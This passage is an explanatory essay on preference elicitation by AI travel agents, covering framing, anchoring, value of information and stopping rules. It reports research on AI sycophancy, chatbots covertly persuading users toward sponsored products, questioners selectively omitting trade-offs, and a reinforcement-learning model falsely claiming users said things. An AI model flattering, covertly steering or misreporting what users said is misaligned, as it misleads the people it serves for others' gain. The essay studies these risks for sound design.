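| 0–2 | Facts about the trip | Earlier questions hardly affect them, and they show which later questions the agent can skip |
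| 2–6 | Objectives, with an open question, a request for more, and then a list | The principal hasn't yet heard any prices or options that could narrow their thinking |
| 6–9 | Limits | The principal is still fresh, and the agent learns what it must not ask them to trade |
| 9–15 | Trade-offs, through hard choices between invented flights | The principal has had time to think about what matters but probably isn't tired yet |
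| 15–17 | How to consult the principal | They now have a better idea of the decisions the agent will face |
| 17–20 | The most important trade-off again, reversed, and a short summary to correct | This leaves several minutes between the two versions of the question |

The sequence shows real flights only at the end, though there is a good case for showing them sooner. Real options remind people of objectives that weren't on any list, and help the agent see which questions could change the booking. But the principal may start to favor one flight and adjust their answers to fit it.

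In the job experiment in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated the importance of job features before seeing two job offers. They gave an average of 5.7 out of 8 to the features on which the job they later chose was worse. That average had fallen to 4.6 when they chose, and a week later it had risen only to 4.75. An agent that shows real flights early should therefore ask about the main trade-off first.

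Questions about limits could also come after the trade-off questions, because people sometimes soften an absolute rule once they consider a concrete case. Survey designers often leave sensitive questions until late, when respondents have had time to get comfortable. A reasonable compromise is to ask about limits early and return to any vague ones after the trade-offs, without pressing the principal to relax them.

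Someone who learns best from examples may find four minutes of open questions frustrating. The agent can let them start with two or three hard choices and ask what they considered when choosing, though those choices may then influence which objectives they list.

The strongest reason to abandon the sequence is that the principal may not have twenty minutes. If they have only five, the agent should ask for the date, the most it can spend without checking with them, and anything it must never do. It can ask later how much an hour of their time is worth.

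## Wording, answer formats and the interviewer's influence

In a five-minute interview, the wording of one question may determine which ticket the agent buys. People often give a higher figure when asked "What discount would make you give up the refund?" than when asked "What would you pay to add a refund?", though both questions are about the value of the refund. The answer format and the agent's own remarks can also change the result.

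### Gains, losses and defaults

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran a famous test of wording, which Bookmate reproduces. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programs, described by how many people would die. With the first program, 400 people would die. With the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

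| Description | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life counts for a little less. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third as much to them as saving 600, so they prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Each additional death also counts for a little less, so a certain loss of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, and people gamble.

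The effect has replicated very well. FORRT's *Framing Effect* describes a replication by 36 laboratories with more than 6,000 people, and FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* puts the difference at 0.60 standard deviations. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the wording was ambiguous, since "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the problem with precise wording and still found the effect.

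In another replication that FORRT lists, more than 7,000 people said whether they would go to another branch of a store to save money on one of two items. When the discount was on the cheap item, 49% said they would go, but only 32% did when the same discount was on the expensive one. A principal might likewise change flights to save $50 on a $100 fare but not on a $900 fare.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, an agent can easily avoid the problem by describing what the principal would end up paying in each case, without calling any of it a loss or a saving.

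A default also gives people a starting point. In the gift certificate and mayoral experiments, people favored whatever they would get by doing nothing, which query theory may explain. So an agent that says "I've added the refundable option, is that OK?" will probably get a "yes" more often than one that asks "Do you want me to add it?" The agent should name both tickets without preselecting either.

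### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People can also contradict themselves when the description stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99%, to win $4 | 1%, to lose $1 | $3.95 |
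| Long shot | 33%, to win $16 | 67%, to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. Few chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet, and 144 never did. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

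Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. The $16 prize therefore raises the price they give for the long shot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds influence them more.

The students in this experiment were only imagining the bets. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and several chances to change their answers. In 32% of cases they still chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and in 5% they did the opposite. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

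Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried buying prices. Students who imagined owning the long shots had asked for $3.56 more than the bets were worth on average. Another group, asked what they would pay to play, offered about four cents less than the bets' average value. The second group saw different bets with smaller prizes, which accounts for some of the gap. Reversals were less common with buying prices but still occurred.

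An agent seeking compensation for a delayed flight might be able to claim either $100, which the airline pays 95% of the time, or $320, which it pays 30% of the time. The principal might prefer the $100 claim but, when asked what each claim is worth, put a higher value on the $320 one. Since the agent has to file one claim, it should ask the principal to choose. It should ask for a price when it needs one, for example before it bids for an upgrade.

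### The most important feature wins too often

Asking people to choose between options also introduces a bias. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described the prominence effect, in which the feature people consider most important counts for more when they choose between two options than when they adjust one to match the other.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested this with 1,217 adults in Sweden. One cancer treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other killed nobody, but its cost was left blank. Participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the same two treatments, with their own figure included.

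90% of people picked the safer treatment, though their choices should have split roughly evenly if they had really found the treatments equally attractive. Across this scenario and a similar one about back surgery, people chose the safer option 92% of the time. Experts on health-care priorities, 126 in all, chose it 84% of the time, so professional experience helped only a little.

The analysis leaves out nearly half of the Swedish participants, who gave the safer cancer treatment a cost no higher than the riskier one's. Persson and colleagues think most of them were refusing to put a price on lives. They also can't rule out that the remaining participants named costs that were too low. If so, those participants' choices reflected what they wanted better than their figures did. The contrast was also unusually stark because one treatment removed the risk completely.

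One reason for the effect may be that people want a choice they can defend, and "nobody dies" is easy to defend. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers another: choosing makes people look for differences between the options, while matching makes them look for a way to make the options equal.

A few hard choices are the quickest way to learn a principal's trade-offs, but if the principal cares most about journey time, their choices may overstate what an hour is worth to them. The agent can check by turning one choice into a matching question. Our principal chose a flight that was three hours shorter over one that was $150 cheaper, so an hour seemed to be worth at least $50. If they now say that a $120 discount would make the longer flight just as good, the figure is $40.

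Training might reduce the effect, as it seemed to for the two oyster habitat managers in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, but few travelers would sit through it.

### Judging one option or two

Some features mean little until people have something to compare them with. Most travelers cannot tell whether 33 inches of legroom is generous or cramped, but they can see that it is better than 29. A 2 a.m. arrival sounds bad even without a comparison. The psychologist Christopher Hsee called this difference evaluability and used it to explain why people rank options differently when they see them separately than when they see them side by side.

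Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found that even moral judgments depend on the answer format. Participants compared nine pairs of programs for treating an invented cancer. In each pair, one program saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom, such as painful sores. People who chose between the programs or rated them favored the one that saved more lives 60% of the time. People who instead filled in a missing survival rate to make the programs equal gave answers that favored it 85% of the time.

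Different people did each task in that study, so Lemli and Landy also had 138 students do two of the tasks at least 13 days apart. These students favored saving lives 59% of the time when matching and 44% when choosing or rating.

In a third study, everyone gave ratings, but some people saw the programs in pairs and others saw them one at a time. Those who saw pairs rated the programs that saved more lives as more ethical. The others rated the two types about equally, probably because a survival rate of 84% is hard to judge without another to compare it with. About half of the participants failed a comprehension check and were left out, but including them gave similar results.

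An agent should therefore show flights side by side when they differ in technical features, or give a typical figure ("most seats on this route have 30 inches"). But comparison can also exaggerate small differences. The principal will sit in only one seat and may never notice the extra inch they paid $40 for. For features like that, the agent can describe the cheaper flight alone and ask, "Is there anything about this you'd want to change?"

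### Picking the most and least important

When a principal has a long list of objectives, best-worst scaling can help the agent decide which ones deserve a trade-off question. The principal sees a few objectives at a time and picks only the most and least important. The German patients found this the easiest of the five methods they tried. The agent could ask for a ranking instead, but the middle of a ranking is unreliable. An objective's score is its "most important" picks minus its "least important" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. If "arriving rested" appears six times and the principal picks it as most important four times and least important once, it scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

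Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had about 200 people order ten life values, such as security and tradition, twice within minutes, half using rankings and half using best-worst questions. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement between the two attempts was 0.47 for rankings and 0.69 for best-worst questions. Among those who used rankings, 81% changed which value they put sixth and 54% changed their first choice.

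The best-worst sessions gave more repeatable answers but took longer, averaging 8.6 minutes compared with 4.6 for the ranking sessions. Some of the improvement may come from collecting more answers, because each best-worst attempt involved 22 picks. People can also repeat an answer that doesn't describe them well.

Changing the wording reduced agreement between participants' answers more than changing the method did. Some participants saw a value's name the first time, such as "benevolence", and examples of it the second time, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". Agreement between their two best-worst attempts was 0.41, compared with 0.82 for people who saw the same words twice. An agent should therefore keep using the principal's own words, because if it asks about "comfort" in one session and "a seat you can sleep in" in the next, it may record a change in preference that never happened.

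Best-worst questions have the same flaw as "How important is price?", so the agent can use them to shorten a list but still needs trade-off questions to set the weights.

### Numbers and hints from the interviewer

An interviewer who mentions a number can influence the numbers a person gives afterward. In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with higher digits offered more, although they could see that the digits had nothing to do with the products. Their offers were still consistent with one another, with better wine getting a higher offer than ordinary wine. The researchers called this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent comparisons "coherent arbitrariness".

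If this happens in an interview, consistency checks won't catch it. An agent that opens by mentioning $100 an hour might hear that one hour is worth $80, two hours $160 and five hours $400. If it had opened with $20, the same principal might have said $30, $60 and $150. Each set of answers is consistent, but at least one is wrong. The evidence Collins quotes suggests the risk may be small, but the agent loses nothing by letting the principal name the first figure. The agent can then compare that figure with something outside the interview, such as what the principal paid to save time on their last trip.

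Follow-up questions can hint at an answer even when they contain no numbers. "How much legroom do you need, since comfort matters so much to you?" assumes a preference the principal may never have stated, and answering the question is easier than disputing it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found no reports of the interviewers inventing questions or asking them out of order, but described the quality of their follow-ups as unclear. A designer can therefore write the most important questions in advance, have the agent ask them word for word, and check transcripts for follow-ups that assume an answer.

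### Do AI interviewers change people's minds?

A language model can shift people's views without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They rated their view from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a group who only recorded their own opinions.

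| What the researchers told the model | Shift compared with no conversation |
|---|---|
| Argue that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Argue that it has gone too far | +0.38 |
| Nothing about which side to take | −0.37 |

Another model classified GPT-4o as sycophantic (flattering people or avoiding challenging them) in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned side. Sycophancy had no detectable link with how far people's opinions moved, but it was associated with people enjoying the conversation more and feeling that GPT-4o agreed with them. So a principal who found the interview pleasant and fair may still have been influenced. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), for example, respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but those ratings measure only how impartial it seemed to them.

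GPT-4o is now retired, and people may hold their seat preferences more or less firmly than their political views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a larger study with more everyday decisions, had less worrying results. Its 1,500 American participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, including saving money, choosing investments and pricing bags of coffee. They said which way they were leaning, and for most tasks they then chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding.

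The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat, apparently because the chatbot still told them things they hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less but still didn't widen. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the chatbot's bias to push people further apart.

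That is good for someone who wants advice but mixed for an interviewer, because two principals with different tastes should get different flights. If a conversation moves both toward the middle, it may have corrected their mistakes or weakened a real difference between them, and questions of taste have no right answer to check against.

It is also unclear whether the market will reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred models that validated them. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. There may be a limit to how much agreement people want.

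A personal agent could be more persuasive than the chatbots in these studies for two reasons, and a designer should treat both as risks. First, it has personal information about its principal. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated or read statements on controversial topics, and their views moved more when the model had personal information about them. Second, the agent can write the principal's answers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that favored one side, and the views they later reported moved toward that side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, people didn't notice the shift, and telling them about the bias before or afterward didn't reduce it.

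Suggested replies, such as buttons that read "Cheapest is fine" and "I'd pay for comfort", work much like autocomplete. The agent should leave them out when it asks about objectives and trade-offs. It should also save its opinions, including "good choice", until the principal has finished answering.

### When the agent's maker gains from the answer

Any influence described so far has been accidental, but a company that earns a commission on some flights has a reason to influence the principal on purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well deliberate influence could work. They secretly marked a random fifth of an eBook catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it to keep.

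| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The drop with labels was not statistically significant, so disclosure offered little protection. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias, and 15% did when it hid its intent. People weren't obviously worse off, since those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book when offered a dollar for it about as often as those who had used the search engine. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably no worse than the others. Choosing a bad flight would also do more harm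 than choosing a dull novel.

An agent could also steer the principal by choosing what to ask, without praising anything. Suppose its maker earns a commission on Flight B, which is refundable, and both flights have window seats. The agent asks, "Which matters more to you, a refund or a window seat?" The principal honestly says "a refund", and the agent recommends B without raising the $250 difference in price.

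Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether the choice of questions could steer a recommendation, using simulated shoppers who answered truthfully. A separate model, which was not told who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. With neutral questions, it picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure was 70%. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from one product changed nothing. The test was small and artificial, so it doesn't show that any company does this, but *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) already analyzes auctions in which advertisers bid on the question an assistant asks.

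One-sided questions are hard to spot afterward because every recommendation fits the answers. Li had a model review 20 of the slanted conversations, and it rated all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said. It also flagged that none of the 20 questions covered the real trade-off, so an auditor should check what the agent did not ask. Adding a second, neutral question removed nearly all the harm. A simple safeguard is to require the agent to ask about every feature on which the leading options differ substantially, regardless of who pays the commission.

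### Four questions rewritten

| Biased question | What is wrong with it | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to risk losing $450 if you have to cancel?" | It mentions only a loss | "The $450 ticket costs $450 whether or not you go. The $570 ticket costs $570 if you go and nothing if you cancel. There's about a one-in-five chance you'll cancel. Which would you take?" |
| "Would you pay $300 extra to fly nonstop? If not, how much?" | The $300 may pull up the answer | "What's the most extra you'd pay to fly nonstop?" |
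| "Since you like to be comfortable, how much legroom do you need?" | It assumes that legroom matters | "On a flight this long, does legroom affect which ticket you'd choose, or not?" |
| "Which matters more, a refund or a window seat?" | It leaves out price and journey time | "Flight B costs $250 more, takes eight hours less and is refundable. Which of those differences matters most to you?" |

The first fairer version is long and would be hard to follow over the phone. On a call, the agent can read out one ticket, pause, then read out the other. The second version asks for a price, so the agent should follow it with a choice between two actual fares.

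### When two fair wordings disagree

Two questions can produce different answers even when neither is slanted. Suppose the principal says they would pay $90 to make a ticket refundable, but later says they would need a $160 discount to give up the refund. As with the two answers about a shorter flight, the agent should record the range, $90 to $160, and note which wording produced each figure.

Often the range is enough. If the refund costs $40, the agent should add it, and if it costs $250, the agent shouldn't.

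But if two tickets are identical except that the refundable one costs $120 more, the wording of the question would decide which one the agent buys. The agent should ask again, showing the full cost of both tickets, as in the table. It can also mention the earlier answers: "You've told me a refund is worth $90 to you, and also $160. This one costs $120." The principal's reply settles this purchase, and the agent should add it to the record without deleting the range. If the range had been $20 to $400, asking again would probably just produce another number. The agent would do better to explain how refunds work and ask what happened the last time the principal had to cancel something.

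## Choosing the next question, and knowing when to stop

Asking again about the refund was worth the principal's time because the answer decided which ticket the agent bought. Many other questions would take just as long without affecting the booking. An agent can use active preference learning to tell which questions are worth asking. To do this, it needs a prior (the probabilities it initially assigns to what the principal may want) and an estimate of how often people answer wrongly. After each answer, the agent updates the probabilities and scores the remaining questions again.

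### What one answer is worth

Setting refundability aside, suppose a new principal must choose between Flight A and Flight B, which costs $250 more and saves eight hours. Based on earlier customers, the agent estimates a 0.4 chance that this principal values an hour at $60 and a 0.6 chance that they value it at $20. At $60 an hour, the time saved is worth $480, so B is $230 better than A. At $20 an hour, it is worth $160, so B is $90 worse.

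An agent that has to book without asking should book B, because B's expected advantage is 0.4 × $230 − 0.6 × $90 = $38. B will be the wrong choice for 60% of such principals, but each of those mistakes is fairly small, at $90.

The agent could instead ask, "Would you pay $40 to save an hour?" Assume that people's answers match what they really want 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

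P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) × P(θ) / P(y)

Here θ is what an hour is worth to the principal and *y* is their answer. The chance of a "yes" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After a "yes", the chance that an hour is worth $60 rises to 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. After a "no", it falls to 0.08/0.56, or 0.14.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Chance that an hour is worth $60 | B's average advantage over A | Booking |
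|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.44 | 0.73 | $142.73 | B |
| No | 0.56 | 0.14 | −$44.29 | A |

Booking A counts as $0 on this scale, so the average result after asking is 0.44 × $142.73 = $62.80, about $25 more than the $38 the agent could expect without asking. Even a question that everyone answered correctly would be worth only $54, because the best the agent can do is book B for the 40% who gain $230 from it (0.4 × $230 = $92, less the $38).

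### Information gain or value?

The calculation above gives the value of a question, which in general is

V(q) = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

where *U(a)* is how good action *a* is for the principal, E is the average over what they may want, and each "max" picks the best action. The sum runs over the possible answers.

Information gain leaves the actions out. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The information gain of a question is the average fall in entropy:

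IG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y) × H(θ | y)

In the example, the agent starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the principal's time and has 0.70 on average after the answer, a gain of 0.27 bits. Asking about aisle or window seats yields a full bit if half of all travelers prefer each and they answer reliably, but the answer doesn't help the agent choose between two flights that offer both.

Value is therefore the better score when the agent knows the options. In a first interview the agent often doesn't know them, because the principal hasn't yet asked for a flight, so it has to use some form of information gain. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise, scoring a question by how much the answer would reveal about a chosen set of later answers rather than about the person in general. An agent that books travel could similarly score each question by how well the answer would predict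 the principal's choices between typical flights.

Permission should be considered separately from preferences. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts a change in what an agent is authorized to do as part of a question's value. The answer to "May I spend $700?" may tell the agent little about the principal's tastes, but the agent can't book B without a "yes".

### Unreliable answers

The question's $25 value depends heavily on people answering correctly 80% of the time. Flight B remains the better choice unless the chance that an hour is worth $60 falls below 28%. If people answered correctly only 60% of the time, a "no" would lower that chance from 40% to 31%, so the agent would book B either way. The question would still yield about 0.03 bits of information, but it would be worth nothing because the answer couldn't change the booking. When a principal has no settled view, an explanation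 or some examples may therefore be a better use of a minute than another question.

Reliability also varies from person to person. Someone who values an hour at $200 will answer the $40 question easily, while someone who values it at $41 will answer almost at random. The usual way to account for this is the choice formula introduced with sample choices, in which people choose more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option.

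None of this corrects for the effects of order and wording, because the calculation treats errors as independent.

### From prenatal tests to language models

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied this approach to prenatal testing. The tests can detect Down syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, and the usual advice was to test every pregnant woman over 35. The right choice depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome, but the decision model had 108 of them, too many to ask about one by one.

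Their program began with a prior learned from other women's preferences. At each step it worked out the best plan so far and the expected loss from following it. If that loss was below a set threshold, it stopped. Otherwise it asked the question with the highest value. In tests on preferences that 51 women had given for an earlier study, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. Some cases took 16. The questions also tended to be easy, because they were usually far from the point where the woman would have found the two options equally good. Because the preferences had been collected beforehand, the tests couldn't show how the women would have reacted to the program's questions.

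*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) adds the possibility of wrong answers and a penalty for each question, and shows why considering one question at a time can fail. In a simplified version of its example, there are six prizes in a ring. The user loves two neighboring prizes and hardly cares about the other four, but the system doesn't know which two they love. It can enter the user in a draw between any two neighbors, or give them a seventh prize for certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seventh prize is worth about 0.75, and a draw between the two prizes they love is worth 0.95.

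Suppose the system asks about one prize and the user loves it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best draw is worth 0.725 on average, so the safe prize remains the better choice. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that plans only one question ahead will ask nothing, even though a second question would identify the pair. Boutilier's program planned whole sequences, but its rough approximations sometimes made it get stuck in loops or ask nonsensical questions.

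Both systems needed a person to list the possible outcomes in advance. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to GPT-4. For news articles, their system works like this:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them.
2. A statistical model creates many imaginary readers, each with a different set of weights on the features. Weights vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked highly.
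3. The model finds the comparison between two pairs of features that has the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question with examples.
5. After the answer, the model gives more influence to the imaginary readers who would probably have given it, and generates a new set from them.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. The full system improved its predictions more than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions. The wording mattered too, because people who had to interpret the raw features themselves were much harder to predict. People's own rankings of the features also predicted their choices poorly.

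When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but the statistical model couldn't use free-form answers. The feature list was also fixed, so no comparison could reveal that a reader cared about something GPT-4 hadn't listed. A method like this should therefore come after the open questions about objectives.

*BED-LLM* (2025) describes the person in a paragraph of text instead of a set of weights. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, a rating model scored recommendations higher when they followed questions with high information gain than when they followed questions from a model told only to ask good ones.

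Choosing each question by its calculated value can make an interview feel disjointed, since the best next question may jump from layovers to legroom and back. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They took complete profiles of film fans, removed one detail at a time starting with the most specific, and taught the model to ask for the next missing detail. It learned to ask about genres before directors. A travel agent could combine the two approaches by choosing the most valuable questions within one topic and finishing that topic before starting another.

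### How CAPE fills in what it hasn't asked

Five questions can't cover every preference, but preferences tend to be related. A principal who refuses an overnight layover probably won't like a 5 a.m. departure either. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built their algorithm CAPE around these relationships. They tested it on people's preferences for how an AI model explains things, for example with humor or with formal definitions.

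Before it meets a new user, CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences occur together. It then:

1. starts with the probabilities that fit the population as a whole;
2. calculates, for each preference it hasn't asked about, how much the answer would reveal about what kind of user this is;
3. asks about one of the preferences with the highest scores;
4. applies Bayes' rule, which changes its predictions about all the other preferences as well;
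5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has asked five questions;
6. predicts the complete profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

(On some topics CAPE used a simpler score, which picks the preference it is least certain about.)

In one example, CAPE first asked two users whether they wanted a conversational tone. The first did, so it asked about humor next. The second was strongly against it, so it asked about formal definitions. After five questions, it had found all three of each user's main preferences. Another model had been trained by reinforcement learning, practicing on many conversations and getting rewards for good final answers. It asked both users the same five questions and found one preference for the first user and none for the second.

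The main scores run from 0% for an answer that ignores the user's preferences to 100% for one written with the full profile. Averaged over four sets of problems, they were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A small language model told to ask informative questions | 25.3% |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| No questions, assuming average preferences | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 80.8% |

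With five questions, CAPE scored only about five points higher than a good guess made without asking anything, and the reinforcement learning model would have done better by asking nothing. Most of CAPE's advantage came from the connections between preferences. Choosing each question adaptively helped only a little, since five chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

All the users were simulated. They gave short, consistent answers, and a language model judged the results. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would be noisier and that CAPE doesn't help people form preferences they haven't considered. Simulated users can also reward the wrong behavior. When they gave longer, more helpful answers, the reinforcement learning model learned to claim the user had said things they hadn't, and the simulated users accepted the false claims.

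### What happens to someone unusual

Filling gaps with other people's preferences works worst for people who differ from them. Suppose 90% of those who choose the cheapest fare don't mind leaving at 6 a.m. One principal always buys the cheapest fare but has to take a child to school, so an early flight would cost them $40 in babysitting. The agent knows only that this principal buys the cheapest fare, so it expects a question about early flights to save 0.1 × $40 = $4. If asking costs $5, it won't ask. Not asking is right on average, but this principal loses $40, and because the agent didn't ask, it may make the same mistake next time.

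*When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, studies this problem with a simple model. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference differs from the group's with probability *p*. The AI asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is U = n − k − B, where *B* is the number of wrong guesses, so each question reduces the benefit by as much as a wrong guess does.

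Take six preferences, let 90% of users belong to the larger group, and set *p* to zero, so that one answer reveals everything.

| | Benefit to the majority | Benefit to the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| One question | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

An AI that maximizes the average asks nothing and gets everything wrong for the minority. Asking can also be pointless when *p* is close to one half, because group membership then barely predicts anyone's preferences, so one answer doesn't help the AI guess the others.

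Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as the ones they liked. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, the first one or two questions didn't improve the guesses enough to be worth asking, and four gave the best average result. When the researchers gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine, and then to all ten. In their theoretical model, however, extreme concern for the worst-off eventually makes questions useless, because some unlucky user gets nothing however many the AI asks.

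A personal agent doesn't have to trade one principal's comfort against another's, but its prior comes from other people's answers, so it should never use that prior to infer the principal's limits. For smaller matters, it can state its guess instead of asking: "I've assumed you don't mind leaving at 6 a.m." The principal can ignore that if it's right. If the principal has already given several answers that the prior made very unlikely, the agent should rely less on the prior and ask more.

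### When a few questions do harm

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find out how a user wants something explained. It gave 21 versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude questions from ten sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, for example about jargon or reassurance. A model could ask the user up to five questions before it answered.

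In 61 of 210 combinations of model and subject (29%), the model's answers fit the user worse when it asked questions than when it asked none. Each combination's result is an average over many conversations, so 29% is not the share of individual interviews that went wrong, though it is often described that way.

The researchers suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of an answer that had been fine. An agent that hears "I hate long layovers" could overcorrect by booking a 35-minute connection. Asking too many questions seems a less likely cause, because the models asked only about 1.5 on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445).

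More questions didn't reliably help, either. When the researchers fixed the number at two, four or eight, longer conversations made answers to social questions fit the person's preferences better, but made answers to mathematics and science questions fit them less well. Considering preferences also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% without any preferences to 61.8% when the model received the full profile and 60.1% when it had to ask about them.

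Those models are well out of date, and preferences about explanations differ from preferences about flights. But the comparison with asking nothing is worth copying. A company can run its agent with and without the interview, and if the interview doesn't improve the bookings, it has wasted the principal's time.

### A rule for stopping

The agent should subtract the burden of each question from its value, and stop when no remaining question is worth more than it costs:

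Stop when max [V(q) − c(q)] ≤ 0

where *c(q)* is the cost of asking question *q*. Suppose each question costs the principal $5 in time and annoyance. The first question about an hour is worth $25, so the agent asks it. If the principal says "yes", the agent can stop. A second question of the same reliability couldn't change the booking, because a "no" would only return the probability to 0.4, where B is still ahead. If the principal says "no", there is a 29% chance that a second question would get a "yes" and put B ahead by $38, so that question is worth about $11 and the agent should ask it. It needs a different question from the first, though, or the principal may simply repeat their answer.

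*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models estimated the probabilities themselves and considered only questions with a fixed set of answers. In the flight task, an agent saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Other tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned some competitors, such as "ask until you are 90% confident", for each task. Unlike a fixed confidence level, this rule has the agent ask more questions when a mistake would be more serious.

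The burden of answering a question is hard to quantify. Half a minute costs 50 cents to someone who values an hour at $60, but being interrupted in a meeting is a much greater burden. The burden also grows as people tire, and their answers become less reliable, so a question that was worth asking in minute three may not be worth asking in minute 25.

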